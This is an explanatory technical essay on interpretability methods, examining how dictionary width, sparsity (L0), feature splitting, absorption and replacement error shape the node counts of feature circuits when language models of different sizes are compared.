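# Dictionary width and replacement error when comparing feature circuits across model sizes

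## What a feature circuit is and what its node count measures

A feature circuit is a graph that explains how a language model produced a particular output. Its nodes are the input tokens, the candidate outputs, and the features between them. A feature is a learned unit that fires on some inputs and writes a fixed direction into the model's activations. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. Researchers use these graphs to find the intermediate steps between a prompt and its completion. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) asked the small model Gemma-2 2B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a group of "Texas" features on the path to the answer, Austin.

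The features in a circuit belong to a dictionary, a separate network that researchers train to approximate parts of the model in sparser terms. A different dictionary for the same model gives a different graph for the same prompt, so the number of nodes depends on the dictionary as well as on how complicated the model's computation is. When the counts for a large model and a small one differ, part of the difference may come from their dictionaries. A higher count for the large model therefore doesn't by itself show that it does something more involved.

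### Transformers, neurons and dictionaries

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of *d* numbers. The vector then passes through *L* layers. Each layer contains an attention sublayer, whose attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither sublayer overwrites the vector; each adds its output to it. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, the two updates for token *t* in layer *l* are

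$$x_{\text{mid}}^{l,t} = x_{\text{pre}}^{l,t} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{l,h}\left(x_{\text{pre}}^{l,t};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{l,1:t}\right), \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{l+1,t} = x_{\text{mid}}^{l,t} + \text{MLP}^{l}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{l,t}\right).$$

A token's residual stream is a running total. Each sublayer only adds to it, so one can split the stream at any depth into the contributions of everything that came before. Circuit tracing relies on this property throughout.

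An MLP consists of neurons, and neurons would be the obvious units for a graph. The trouble is that many of them are polysemantic: they fire on several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define in their survey as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A space of *m* dimensions has room for only *m* mutually perpendicular directions, so surplus features must overlap, and a readout of one picks up some of the others. Sparsity makes this tolerable. If two features are rarely active, a decoder with a simple nonlinearity can recover both from a single dimension almost perfectly, while the best linear decoder leaves half the variance of each unexplained. On this account the right unit is a direction in activation space, and a neuron is at best an approximation to one.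 (Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition, as the survey also notes, since they appear whenever perpendicular features happen to lie at an angle to the neuron axes.)

Recent evidence weakens the case against using neurons as circuit nodes. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open dictionaries and found that many of their features are near copies of single neurons. These near copies account for roughly half of all feature activations in late layers. Neurons still look polysemantic over their whole activation range, but at their strongest activations they are about as interpretable as dictionary features. Feature circuits still usually take their nodes from learned dictionaries.

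A dictionary has an encoder and a decoder. It takes a vector *h* of length *d* from somewhere in the model and computes

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where *z* has *n* entries, one per feature, and *n* is much larger than *d*. The function *f* leaves only a small number of those entries above zero. Row *i* of the encoder matrix determines when feature *i* fires, and column *i* of the decoder matrix is the direction it writes.

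Dictionaries differ in what they try to reconstruct. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input, while a per-layer transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts that MLP's output, so it can replace the MLP. This helps with circuits because a sparse-autoencoder feature before an MLP affects one after it through all the MLP's neurons, and the strength of that connection changes with every input. Dunefsky and colleagues showed that between two transcoder features in different layers, the direct contribution at a given token is the earlier feature's activation times a weight that is fixed after training. That weight is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector.

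A cross-layer transcoder goes further. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, write the feature activations at layer ℓ and the reconstructed MLP output as

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

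where JumpReLU sets to zero every value below a learned threshold. A single cross-layer feature can therefore do work that a set of per-layer transcoders would spread over several features in successive layers.

Training balances two aims. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the true output and the reconstruction, which for a cross-layer transcoder means a sum over layers, $\sum_\ell \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2$. The sparsity penalty charges for active features. Dunefsky and colleagues used $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, the sum of the activations times a coefficient; Ameisen and colleagues used

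$$\lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\left(c \cdot \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right),$$

which levels off, so that a strongly active feature costs little more than a moderately active one. In both, λ sets the exchange rate: raise it and fewer features fire, at the price of a worse reconstruction. A TopK dictionary dispenses with the penalty and simply keeps the *k* largest activations.

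Four numbers describe the result. Width is the number of features, per layer or in total. The expansion ratio is the width per layer divided by *d*. L0 is the average number of features active per token, again per layer or summed over layers, and a good deal of confusion comes from leaving out which. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures the replacement error, the part of the model's activity that the dictionary fails to reproduce, as a share of the variance of the activations:

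$$\text{FVU}^{\ell} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell} \rVert^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert y^{\ell} - \bar{y}^{\ell} \rVert^2\right]}.$$

Here $\bar{y}^{\ell}$ is the mean output of the layer. A dictionary that always predicted this mean would score 100%, and a perfect one 0%.

For example, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained a cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers and activation vectors of length 4,096. The transcoder's width is 32,768 features per layer, or about 1.2 million in total, for an expansion ratio of 8. It lets 360 features fire per token across the whole model, an average of 10 per layer. Averaged over layers, the features fail to capture 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs (the FVU).

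### From a prompt to a circuit

Ameisen and colleagues described the procedure that open-source tools have since adopted. In one of their examples, an 18-layer research model called 18L completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

The procedure first replaces the MLPs with the dictionary, which produces a replacement model that only roughly approximates the original. With the largest dictionary for 18L, which has ten million features, the two models agreed on the most likely next token for only half of a set of test prompts, partly because an error in an early layer distorts the input to every later one. To correct these errors, the method adds back the exact difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction at each token and layer. The corrected version, called the local replacement model, matches every activation and output of the original, but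 only on the prompt used to compute the corrections, because another prompt produces different errors.

Two kinds of nonlinearity still stand between one feature and the next. Attention patterns, the weights that set how much each token draws from each earlier token, depend on the input. So do the denominators that transformers use to rescale the residual stream before each sublayer. The method freezes both at the values they took in the original run. What remains between any two features is linear, and the edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

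$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ sums over all the routes, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, that lead from the directions *s* writes to the direction *t* reads. Adding up all the edges into *t* gives its activation before the threshold (plus a constant, in dictionaries with a bias term). So the graph accounts in full for why each feature fired, given the frozen parts.

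The resulting attribution graph has four types of node. In the table below, *T* is the number of tokens in the prompt, *L* the number of layers, and *K* the L0 summed over layers.

| Node | What it stands for | Incoming edges | Number before pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The embedding of one input token | None | *T* |
| Feature | One feature firing at one token | From tokens, errors and earlier features | About *T* × *K* |
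| Error | The replacement error at one token and layer | None | Up to *T* × *L* |
| Output | One candidate for the next token | From tokens, errors and features | A handful |

The circuit-tracer software of Hanna and colleagues uses the most likely next tokens as output nodes. It includes just enough of them to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

Such a graph is far too large to read, so researchers prune it. The usual algorithm ranks nodes by influence, the combined strength of all their paths to the output, and keeps the smallest set that accounts for a chosen share of total influence, typically 80%. It then prunes the edges in a similar way. Ameisen and colleagues report that pruning removes about nine nodes in ten. The remaining graph is the feature circuit, and its node count is the number people compare.

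Even after pruning, the node count may not match the number of steps a person would name. In the acronym graph, three features fire on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, matters for the answer, so Ameisen and colleagues merged the three by hand into a supernode, a group they treat as one node. This reduced the node count for that step from three to one.

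A circuit's node count leaves out some of the computation. Frozen attention patterns have no nodes, so a circuit can show that information moved from one token to another without showing what caused it to move. For example, when a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after a second "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku supplies "Sally". The graph for that prompt shows little more than that "Sally" occurred earlier. It omits the interesting part, which is the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt". Inactive features have no nodes either, although the suppression of a feature sometimes explains an output. In Haiku, features for known entities switch off a group of "can't answer" features, and a graph of active features alone does not show this. A low count may therefore mean that the computation is simple, or that it runs mostly through attention and suppression.

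### How much of the count the researcher chooses

The entries in the table add up to roughly *T* × (*K* + *L* + 1) nodes before pruning. For a 20-token prompt and the Qwen3-8B dictionary described above, that is 7,200 feature nodes, up to 720 error nodes and 20 token nodes. Most of these are feature nodes, and their number depends almost entirely on the product of prompt length and L0. Width is not in the formula and affects the count only indirectly, through which features exist and how many of them survive pruning.

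In this example, Zhuo and colleagues fixed the budget of 360 features per token in advance. Any other number would also have given a working dictionary, but with a different balance between sparsity and error. The training method affects both as well. A JumpReLU dictionary of the same width, trained for the same model, ended up with 452 active features per token, which would raise the 7,200 feature nodes to about 9,000. Its FVU was worse, at 32%, despite the extra nodes.

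The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for 18L has an L0 of 88, and the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, has an L0 of 235. On a 20-token prompt, this means about 1,760 feature nodes for 18L and 4,700 for Haiku. This ratio of 2.7 reflects the researchers' decisions about training the dictionaries as well as any differences between the models, so it doesn't show that Haiku's computation involves 2.7 times as many parts. The researchers aimed for L0 values in the low hundreds because graphs in that range looked interpretable in their interface. For Haiku, they also raised the sparsity penalty as the dictionaries grew, because they had found that L0 would otherwise increase. The two dictionaries also leave out different amounts, with a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% for 18L and 21.7% for Haiku.

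Memory limits can also cap a graph's node count. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), a study of planning in the Qwen3 models, traced edges for at most the 7,500 most influential feature nodes so that the graphs would fit in memory. At 360 active features per token, a prompt of 21 tokens would already exceed that cap. Two graphs that both exceed the cap end up with the same number of feature nodes, even if their sizes would otherwise be quite different.

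Pruning shrinks these numbers without removing the dependence behind them, since the nodes that survive come from the pool that the dictionary supplied.

### One prompt, many prompts

A node count for a single prompt describes one run of the model. Claims about models are usually about tasks, such as addition or subject-verb agreement, which cover many prompts. There are three ways to count nodes for a task, and one count can rise while another falls.

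The per-prompt count is the number of features active on one prompt, or the number that remain after pruning. The union count is the number of distinct features that appear on at least one of a task's prompts. The consensus count is the number that appear on all, or a stated share, of those prompts. A node in an attribution graph is a feature at a particular token, so a feature that fires on five tokens gives five nodes but adds at most one to the union or consensus count.

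Suppose ten prompts each have a circuit of 50 features, of which 5 appear in all ten circuits and 45 appear only in that prompt's circuit. The per-prompt count is 50, the union count is 455 and the consensus count is 5. Now suppose a wider dictionary replaces each of the 5 shared features with ten specialised ones, one for each prompt (feature splitting). The per-prompt count stays at 50, but the union count rises to 500 and the consensus count drops to zero, even though the model has not changed.

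Real cases show the same spread. For 18L, Ameisen and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and mapped the connections among 2,931 features prominent on such problems. By comparison, about 88 features fire on an average token. The 2,931 is a trimmed union because it includes only features active on at least 10 of the prompts, and the total depends on that cut-off. The team also wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that fired on all twelve. A strict consensus count would therefore put the mechanism for saying "during" at zero features, which cannot be a sensible measure of it. Individual features also became less general as the dictionary grew.

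A looser consensus across prompts works better. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced graphs for concepts such as toxicity, sentiment and truthfulness across 100 prompts each. The graphs differed from prompt to prompt at their edges, but the features that best predicted the concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. This is good evidence of a recurring core, although a random feature is a weak baseline and the core's size depends on how often a feature must recur to be included. There is no agreed rule for setting that threshold, and Hanna and colleagues list combining circuits from several prompts into one task mechanism as an open problem.

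This distinction matters when comparing models of different sizes. A larger model could need about as many features on each prompt as a smaller one but use many more specialised features across the whole task. The per-prompt count would then stay flat as model size increased while the union count rose, so two studies using different counts could correctly report different trends.

### Why anyone compares counts across model sizes

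Researchers do most circuit analysis on small models because it costs less, and its value depends partly on whether the findings carry over to large ones. If models use more and more parts for the same task as they grow, explanations will get longer and harder to check. If the parts stay about the same, work on small models is a reasonable guide.

In an influential early study, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared circuits whose nodes were whole attention heads and whole MLPs rather than features. They studied Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data, at sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four simple tasks: indirect object identification, where the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary"; subject-verb agreement; gendered pronouns;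 and giving a war an end year later than its start year. For each model and task, they scored every connection by the estimated damage from corrupting it, then searched for the smallest circuit that reached at least 80% of the full model's performance.

Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and node count, averaged over training checkpoints, was 0.72 for indirect object identification and for subject-verb agreement, 0.9 for the year task and 0.6 for pronouns. These figures come from a handful of models in one family, and node counts sometimes varied widely during training with no clear pattern. On indirect object identification, the one task where the researchers checked the algorithm in detail, models from 160 million parameters upward used largely the same steps, so more nodes did not mean a different or more elaborate method, even in this comparatively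 clean setting.

Counting nodes was straightforward when the nodes were attention heads and MLPs, because the architecture fixes those units. Pythia-70M has 6 layers, each with 8 heads and an MLP, for a total of 54 possible nodes. Pythia-2.8B has 32 layers, each with 32 heads and an MLP, for a total of 1,056. Having more units available could by itself give a larger model's circuits more nodes. But the units are the same for everyone who studies a given model, so researchers can at least report what share of them a circuit uses.

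A model has no fixed set of features. Tigges and colleagues hoped that later work would test their findings on circuits built from sparse-autoencoder features. Hanna and Ameisen have since traced feature circuits in five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using transcoders with 163,840 features per layer. The models' activation vectors range in length from 1,024 to 5,120, so the same width is an expansion ratio of 160 for the smallest model and 32 for the largest. Keeping the expansion ratio equal would have required different widths, and neither choice guarantees an equal L0 or an equal replacement error.

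When a larger model's feature circuit has more nodes than a smaller one's, the difference could come from the model. It could also come from the dictionary's width, its type, how many of its features can fire, the activity it fails to reproduce, or the rule for pruning the circuit. How much can each of these change the count by itself, and can nodes be counted so that any remaining difference comes from the model?

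## How a wider dictionary changes the number of features

The sparsity penalty or the TopK rule still limits how many features fire in a wider dictionary, so doubling the width doesn't double the number of features in a circuit. Some of the extra features respond to things the narrower dictionary missed, while others divide up or recombine what it already covered, and a node count doesn't distinguish between the two kinds.

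### Feature splitting

Researchers at Anthropic first reported feature splitting in 2023. They trained dictionaries of several widths on a one-layer transformer and compared the features for base64, a way of writing binary data as plain letters and digits. The dictionary with 512 features had one base64 feature. The one with 4,096 had three: one fired mostly on letters within base64 strings, one on digits, and one on strings that encode ordinary text. Together, these three seemed to cover the same tokens as the original feature. The dictionary with 16,384 features had many more base64 features. Features from one width sometimes merged at the next, so the splits did not form a neat tree.

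Features split because the sparsity penalty applies only to features that fire. Suppose one general feature covers three contexts in which the model's activations differ slightly. With a single decoder direction, it reconstructs all three only roughly. Three specific features, each with its own direction, would reconstruct them better, and if only one fires at a time, the penalty hardly changes. A wide enough dictionary can therefore lower its loss by splitting the general feature. Keeping the general feature and adding a small correction in each context could be just as accurate, but two features would then fire instead of one, which would raise the penalty.

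The penalty also rewards combining unrelated features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. A narrow dictionary can represent them with six features, two of which fire for a blue square. A wider one can have nine features, one for each combination, so that only one fires. Both reconstruct the input perfectly, but the nine-feature dictionary has the lower loss despite containing no new information.

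In this small example, widening the dictionary lowers some counts and raises others. A circuit for one blue square has two nodes with the narrow dictionary and one with the wide. Across a blue circle, a blue square and a blue triangle, the union count falls from four (blue and the three shapes) to three, and the consensus count falls from one (blue) to zero. Across all nine coloured shapes, the union count rises from six to nine.

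### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a general feature stays in the dictionary but stops firing in some of the cases it should cover, because a more specific feature has taken over its role there. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a clear case in a dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma-2 2B. One feature fires on all but a few of the tokens that start with S. It doesn't fire on "short", although the model has no trouble spelling the word. A feature for the word "short" fires instead.

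To test whether the "short" feature carried the spelling information, the researchers trained a linear classifier to find the direction in activation space that represents "starts with S". The "short" feature's decoder vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with that direction, about a fifth of the general feature's. But the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly as the general one, so it contributes a similar amount. Removing it from the model's activations made the model much worse at naming the first letter. Removing only the part of the feature that remained after taking out its "starts with S" component made little difference.

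Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the training loss. Let $u_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $u_2$ the direction for "short", both of length one and perpendicular to each other. "Short" never occurs without "starts with S". Give the dictionary two features with encoder vectors $e_1, e_2$ and decoder vectors $d_1, d_2$, where a number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

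$$e_1 = u_1 - \delta u_2, \quad e_2 = u_2, \qquad d_1 = u_1, \quad d_2 = u_2 + \delta u_1.$$

For a word such as "sand" the input is $u_1$. The first feature fires at strength 1, the second stays silent, and the reconstruction is exact. For "short" the input is $u_1 + u_2$. The first feature now fires at $1-\delta$ and the second at 1, which gives

$$(1-\delta)\,u_1 + (u_2 + \delta u_1) = u_1 + u_2.$$

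The reconstruction is exact for every δ, so the reconstruction loss has no effect on the choice. The sparsity penalty does. If $p_{11}$ is the probability that both concepts are present and $p_{10}$ the probability of "starts with S" alone, the expected sum of the activations is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10},$$

which is smallest at full absorption, δ = 1. In one of the paper's simulations, the general concept is present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. The expected sum is then 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with it. Training reduces the penalty by a sixth at no cost in accuracy, and the simulated dictionary did learn the absorbed solution. When the concepts occurred independently, it recovered each one correctly.

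A TopK dictionary has no sparsity penalty, but it limits how many features can be active at once, and absorption leaves room for another feature within that limit. The researchers saw the same pattern in a simulation with a closely related design.

In a circuit for the single word "short", full absorption leaves one node instead of two. Across the whole task of naming first letters, the union count goes up because it includes the general S feature plus every word-specific feature that has absorbed it. The general feature also drops out of a strict consensus because it does not fire on "short". In practice, absorption is often partial. When the researchers let the strength of the general concept vary, its feature still fired weakly on some of the overlapping inputs and not at all on others, so the same step would sometimes add one node and sometimes two.

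The researchers found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, several hundred in all, with higher rates in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones. Their measure probably understates the rate, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several specific features together absorb a general one. They warn that describing a behaviour may take many more features than expected.

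### What the extra features contain

If all the extra features in a wide dictionary were split or combined versions of those in a narrow one, a narrow dictionary would be enough, and researchers could agree to use one. Leask and colleagues tested this with a method they call stitching, which inserts a feature from a wide dictionary into a narrow one and checks whether the reconstruction improves. This works because a dictionary's output is a sum of contributions from its features. If the reconstruction improves, the feature adds something the narrow dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the feature duplicates something already there and should replace the old version.

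Researchers trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304 and the same sparsity penalty. Testing every combination of features would have taken too long, so they sorted features by decoder direction. A feature in a wider dictionary counted as novel if its cosine similarity to every feature in the narrower one was below 0.7. When the width went from 768 to 1,536, 43% of the wider dictionary's features (657) were novel. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". The narrower dictionary's squared error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this feature fires than on other inputs, while the wider dictionary's was 0.29 higher.

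The 43% figure depends on the cut-off, and the researchers used 0.4 instead of 0.7 for dictionaries trained on Gemma 2. Still, new features and features that were not new each made up a sizeable part of the wider dictionary.

Adding the novel features raised L0 because more features fired on the same text. Replacing old features with their finer versions lowered it on average because the finer versions were sparser. Overall, doubling the width from 768 to 1,536 raised L0 from 35.2 to 39.5 active features per token. On a 20-token prompt, that would mean about 790 feature nodes at this layer before pruning instead of 704, an increase of 12%.

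Leask and colleagues conclude that no width is the correct one. Narrow dictionaries are incomplete, and many features in wide ones break down into simpler parts, as they showed by training a second dictionary (a meta-SAE) on the first one's decoder vectors. They recommend trying several widths and choosing by the task. This advice is sensible for studying one model but gives no rule for choosing the widths when comparing two. Their evidence comes from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and they did not test dictionaries with millions of features, such as those Ameisen and colleagues used for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

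### Features that tile a continuous range

Splitting has a natural limit if a concept comes in a fixed number of varieties. Some things a model represents vary continuously, however, and a dictionary can go on dividing those almost indefinitely. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small dictionaries on points that lie on a circle. Two numbers are enough to describe any such point. Yet the loss kept falling as the dictionaries grew to dozens of features, each of which fired on a shorter arc of the circle. The researchers call this tiling. (A manifold here is a curve or surface on which the activations for one concept lie.)

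To work out what tiling would do to a large dictionary, they treated training as a problem of allocation. A dictionary has *N* features to share out among the concepts in the model's activations. Concept *i* is present with probability $p_i$ and leaves a loss $L_i(n_i)$ once it has $n_i$ features. Training then solves

$$\min \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

If every concept is simply present or absent, one feature is enough for each. The best strategy is to cover the *N* most common concepts, and a dictionary twice as wide finds twice as many. Suppose instead that every concept is continuous, so that its loss falls gradually, as $n^{-\beta}$, and that the frequency of the *i*-th most common concept falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. When β is smaller than α, the number of concepts found grows only as

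$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, for example, a dictionary with ten times as many features covers about 6.8 times as many concepts. The other added features split common concepts more finely.

A single continuous concept can take up most of a wide dictionary. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case where only the most common concept was continuous and its loss fell very slowly as features were added. A dictionary with 100 million features represented only 3 million concepts, which leaves about 97 million features tiling the continuous one.

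Nobody knows whether real dictionaries do anything like this, because the true values of α and β are unknown. When the simulated points varied in distance from the centre as well as in direction, the dictionaries stopped tiling early. This is encouraging, because activations in real models may well vary in strength in a similar way.

Tiling does not necessarily enlarge the circuit for a single prompt, because each point on the circle is covered by the arcs of only a few features. But a set of prompts spread around the circle would use more features as the dictionary grew, and eventually no single feature would fire on every prompt in the set.

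### One feature becomes three

Suppose a narrow dictionary has one feature that makes the model say "during", and it fires on three test prompts. In a wider dictionary, this feature splits into three more specific features, called its children. The table shows what could happen to the counts if the model itself stays the same.

| What fires | Features per prompt | Union count | Consensus count |
|---|---|---|---|
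| Narrow dictionary: the general feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wide dictionary: a different child on each prompt | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Wide dictionary: the general feature, plus a different child on each prompt | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Wide dictionary: all three children on every prompt | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The choice of prompts matters too. If all three happened to suit the same child, every count would stay at one.

In the last two rows, the per-prompt count rises only if the dictionary allows more features to fire. A TopK dictionary with *k* = 64 has 64 active features per token at any width. If three children fire where one feature did before, two other features have to stop firing, so the unpruned count doesn't change. The pruned circuit could still grow if the children have more influence on the output than the features they displaced. With a fixed sparsity penalty, the number of active features per token (L0)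 can change, as it did in the GPT-2 dictionaries.

A wider dictionary does not necessarily produce a larger circuit. The per-prompt feature count depends mostly on whether L0 is held fixed, while the union and consensus counts can change even when L0 is fixed. Readers can infer little about the models from a difference in circuit size unless they also know the type of count, the dictionary widths and the L0 values.

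### What happens in real dictionaries

The "during" example comes from a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which Ameisen and colleagues found that each feature fired on only some of their twelve prompts, as in the second row of the table. Features appeared to become less general as the dictionaries grew from 300,000 to 30 million features. That fits the account of splitting above, but the evidence is thin because the test covered one word and twelve prompts, and the team published no figures for how quickly generality fell. Part of the change may come from the sparsity penalty, which the team raised along with the width. A narrower dictionary might have kept a more general feature but, as they point out, it would have captured less of the model's computation.

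In a more systematic test, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found much less change. It built circuits for Gemma-2 2B from the features of sparse autoencoders, with one dictionary per layer, and compared widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 features per layer (0.4 million and 1.7 million in total). Each prompt's circuit was the top 10% of scored features, ranked by their estimated effect on the answer. The task's circuit contained the features that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. The paper measured reuse as the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.

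Reuse should fall if widening the dictionary mainly replaces shared features with specialised ones. At the greater width, reuse fell slightly from 41% for two-digit addition, and stayed at 29% for a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects and 22% for indirect object identification. These three tasks had the highest reuse at the narrower width, so the result may not hold for tasks whose circuits vary more.

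Reuse is a ratio, so it can stay stable while the number of features changes. If a wider dictionary doubled both the number of features in each prompt's circuit and the number shared across prompts, reuse would be the same. Li and Subramani report the size of the task circuits only for the narrower dictionaries, where it averaged 226 features. The size of each prompt's circuit also depends partly on their method, which keeps 10% of the features that receive a score. On the narrower dictionaries, between about 10,700 and 31,100 features received a score on each prompt, which gives circuits of roughly 1,070 to 3,110 features.

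Another of their results may explain why widening the dictionary did so little. For indirect object identification, 256 features each appeared in at least half of the prompts. Removing them all left the model's accuracy at 100%, while removing each prompt's own top features made the correct name far less likely. The researchers conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the right name differ from prompt to prompt. Prompts built on a template repeat the same words, so even a very specific feature can recur. Such a feature would have much less chance to recur across twelve separately written sentences that only share a final word. If this explanation is right, the two tests don't conflict, and the effect of width on a consensus count depends on how alike the prompts are.

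Shabalin and Piotrowski held L0 fixed at 64 active features per token while training TopK transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B at widths from 32,000 to a million. They trained each width twice, from different random starting weights. They counted a feature as recurring if the other run contained a feature with closely matching encoder and decoder vectors. The last column below is the share of activations multiplied by 64.

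| Width | Recurring features | Share of dictionary | Share of activations | Recurring features active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32k | 9,800 | 30% | 29.6% | 19 |
| 65k | 13,000 | 20% | 24.9% | 16 |
| 128k | 16,500 | 13% | 21.6% | 14 |
| 256k | 20,400 | 8% | 20.4% | 13 |
| 1M | 22,000 | 2% | 13.7% | 9 |

Before pruning, this layer contributes 64 feature nodes per token at every width, so the count doesn't show the effect of width. If the researchers retrained the dictionary, about 19 of the 64 would have a close match at the smallest width, but only about 9 would at the largest. The last increase in width, from 256,000 to a million features, added only about 1,600 features that recur after retraining.

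This sweep measured whether features recur between training runs, not between prompts. Low recurrence doesn't prove that the features that fail to recur are meaningless. Two runs could divide the same continuous range at different points, so few individual features would match even though both sets covered the range equally well.

### Are the finer features real?

The Anthropic team that first described splitting suspected that the finer features were the real ones. In their view, a model contains a very large set of specific features, many pointing in nearly the same direction, and a narrow dictionary merges these into summaries. Their base64 features give this view some support. The tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. The feature for digits in base64 text therefore raises the probability of a digit coming next much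 less than the feature for letters does. A single general feature with one fixed effect on the output couldn't produce this difference.

Some tiling may also be real. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found features that each fire most at a particular position within a line of text, which helps the model start new lines in the right place. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined eight such features in Gemma 3 4B. Seven of them followed the response of a single neuron, so that division of the line already exists in the model's neurons and is not an artifact of the dictionary.

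The other reading is that many fine-grained features are artefacts of the sparsity loss. The coloured shapes and the absorption proof both show that training can favour compound features even when simpler ones would reconstruct the activations perfectly. A feature for "blue square" would then reflect the sparsity penalty more than the model.

The low recurrence in very wide dictionaries also looks like an artefact, though perhaps of a different kind. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's TopK transcoders with 262,000 features, most features were not near copies of neurons, and the encoder vectors of those features often stayed close to their random starting values, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. Part of what such a feature responds to is therefore left over from the start of training. They report that splitting and absorption do not appear in their transcoders by default, so those processes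 may not have caused the fall in recurrence. In a transcoder of the same width trained with JumpReLU, most of the features that ever fired had moved well away from their starting values, so the training method may be partly responsible.

Both readings are probably right about some features. The stitching experiments found both new information and reworked old information in the same dictionary, and the base64 and "short" features are examples of each. The share of new information seems to fall as dictionaries get wider. Going from 768 to 1,536 features in GPT-2 Small added a lot of new information, whereas the last fourfold increase in Gemma 3 4B added almost nothing that a second training run could reproduce. The models and kinds of dictionary differ, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

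If the finer features are real, a narrow dictionary makes the union count too low. If they are compounds, a wide dictionary can inflate the count by including the same few concepts many times in different combinations, and its circuits for single prompts look simpler than the computation they describe. Supernodes are one attempt to recover the coarser level. Another is Matryoshka dictionaries, which are trained to keep general features alongside specific ones. Merging two features that split from the same parent loses nothing if they have the same effects on later features and on the output. Merging the letter and digit features for base64 would lose information, because they lead to different predictions.

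## How much dictionaries leave unexplained as models grow

Researchers can lower replacement error by adding features to the dictionary or by letting more of them fire at once, which raises L0. A fair test of whether error grows with model size therefore has to hold width and L0 fixed. In the most direct test of this kind, on models related to GPT-4, error did grow. The pattern is less regular among the dictionaries researchers use for circuits, where width and L0 often change along with the model.

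### Error against width and sparsity

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK dictionaries on GPT-4's residual stream, five sixths of the way through the network. They varied the width *n* and the number of active features *k*, and trained each dictionary until its error stopped improving. Their error measure is equivalent to FVU, and this formula fitted their results:

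$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-0.017-0.042\ln k} \;+\; e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

The part that contains *n* shrinks as the dictionary gets wider, and it shrinks faster when *k* is larger. The part without *n* sets a minimum error that extra width doesn't reduce, although a larger *k* lowers it slightly. The formula holds only while *k* is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial as *k* approaches the length of the activation vector.

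Putting numbers into the formula gives these errors:

| Width | Error at *k* = 32 | Error at *k* = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 43% | 35% |
| 1 million | 36% | 28% |
| 16 million | 30% | 23% |
| Unlimited | 20% | 18% |

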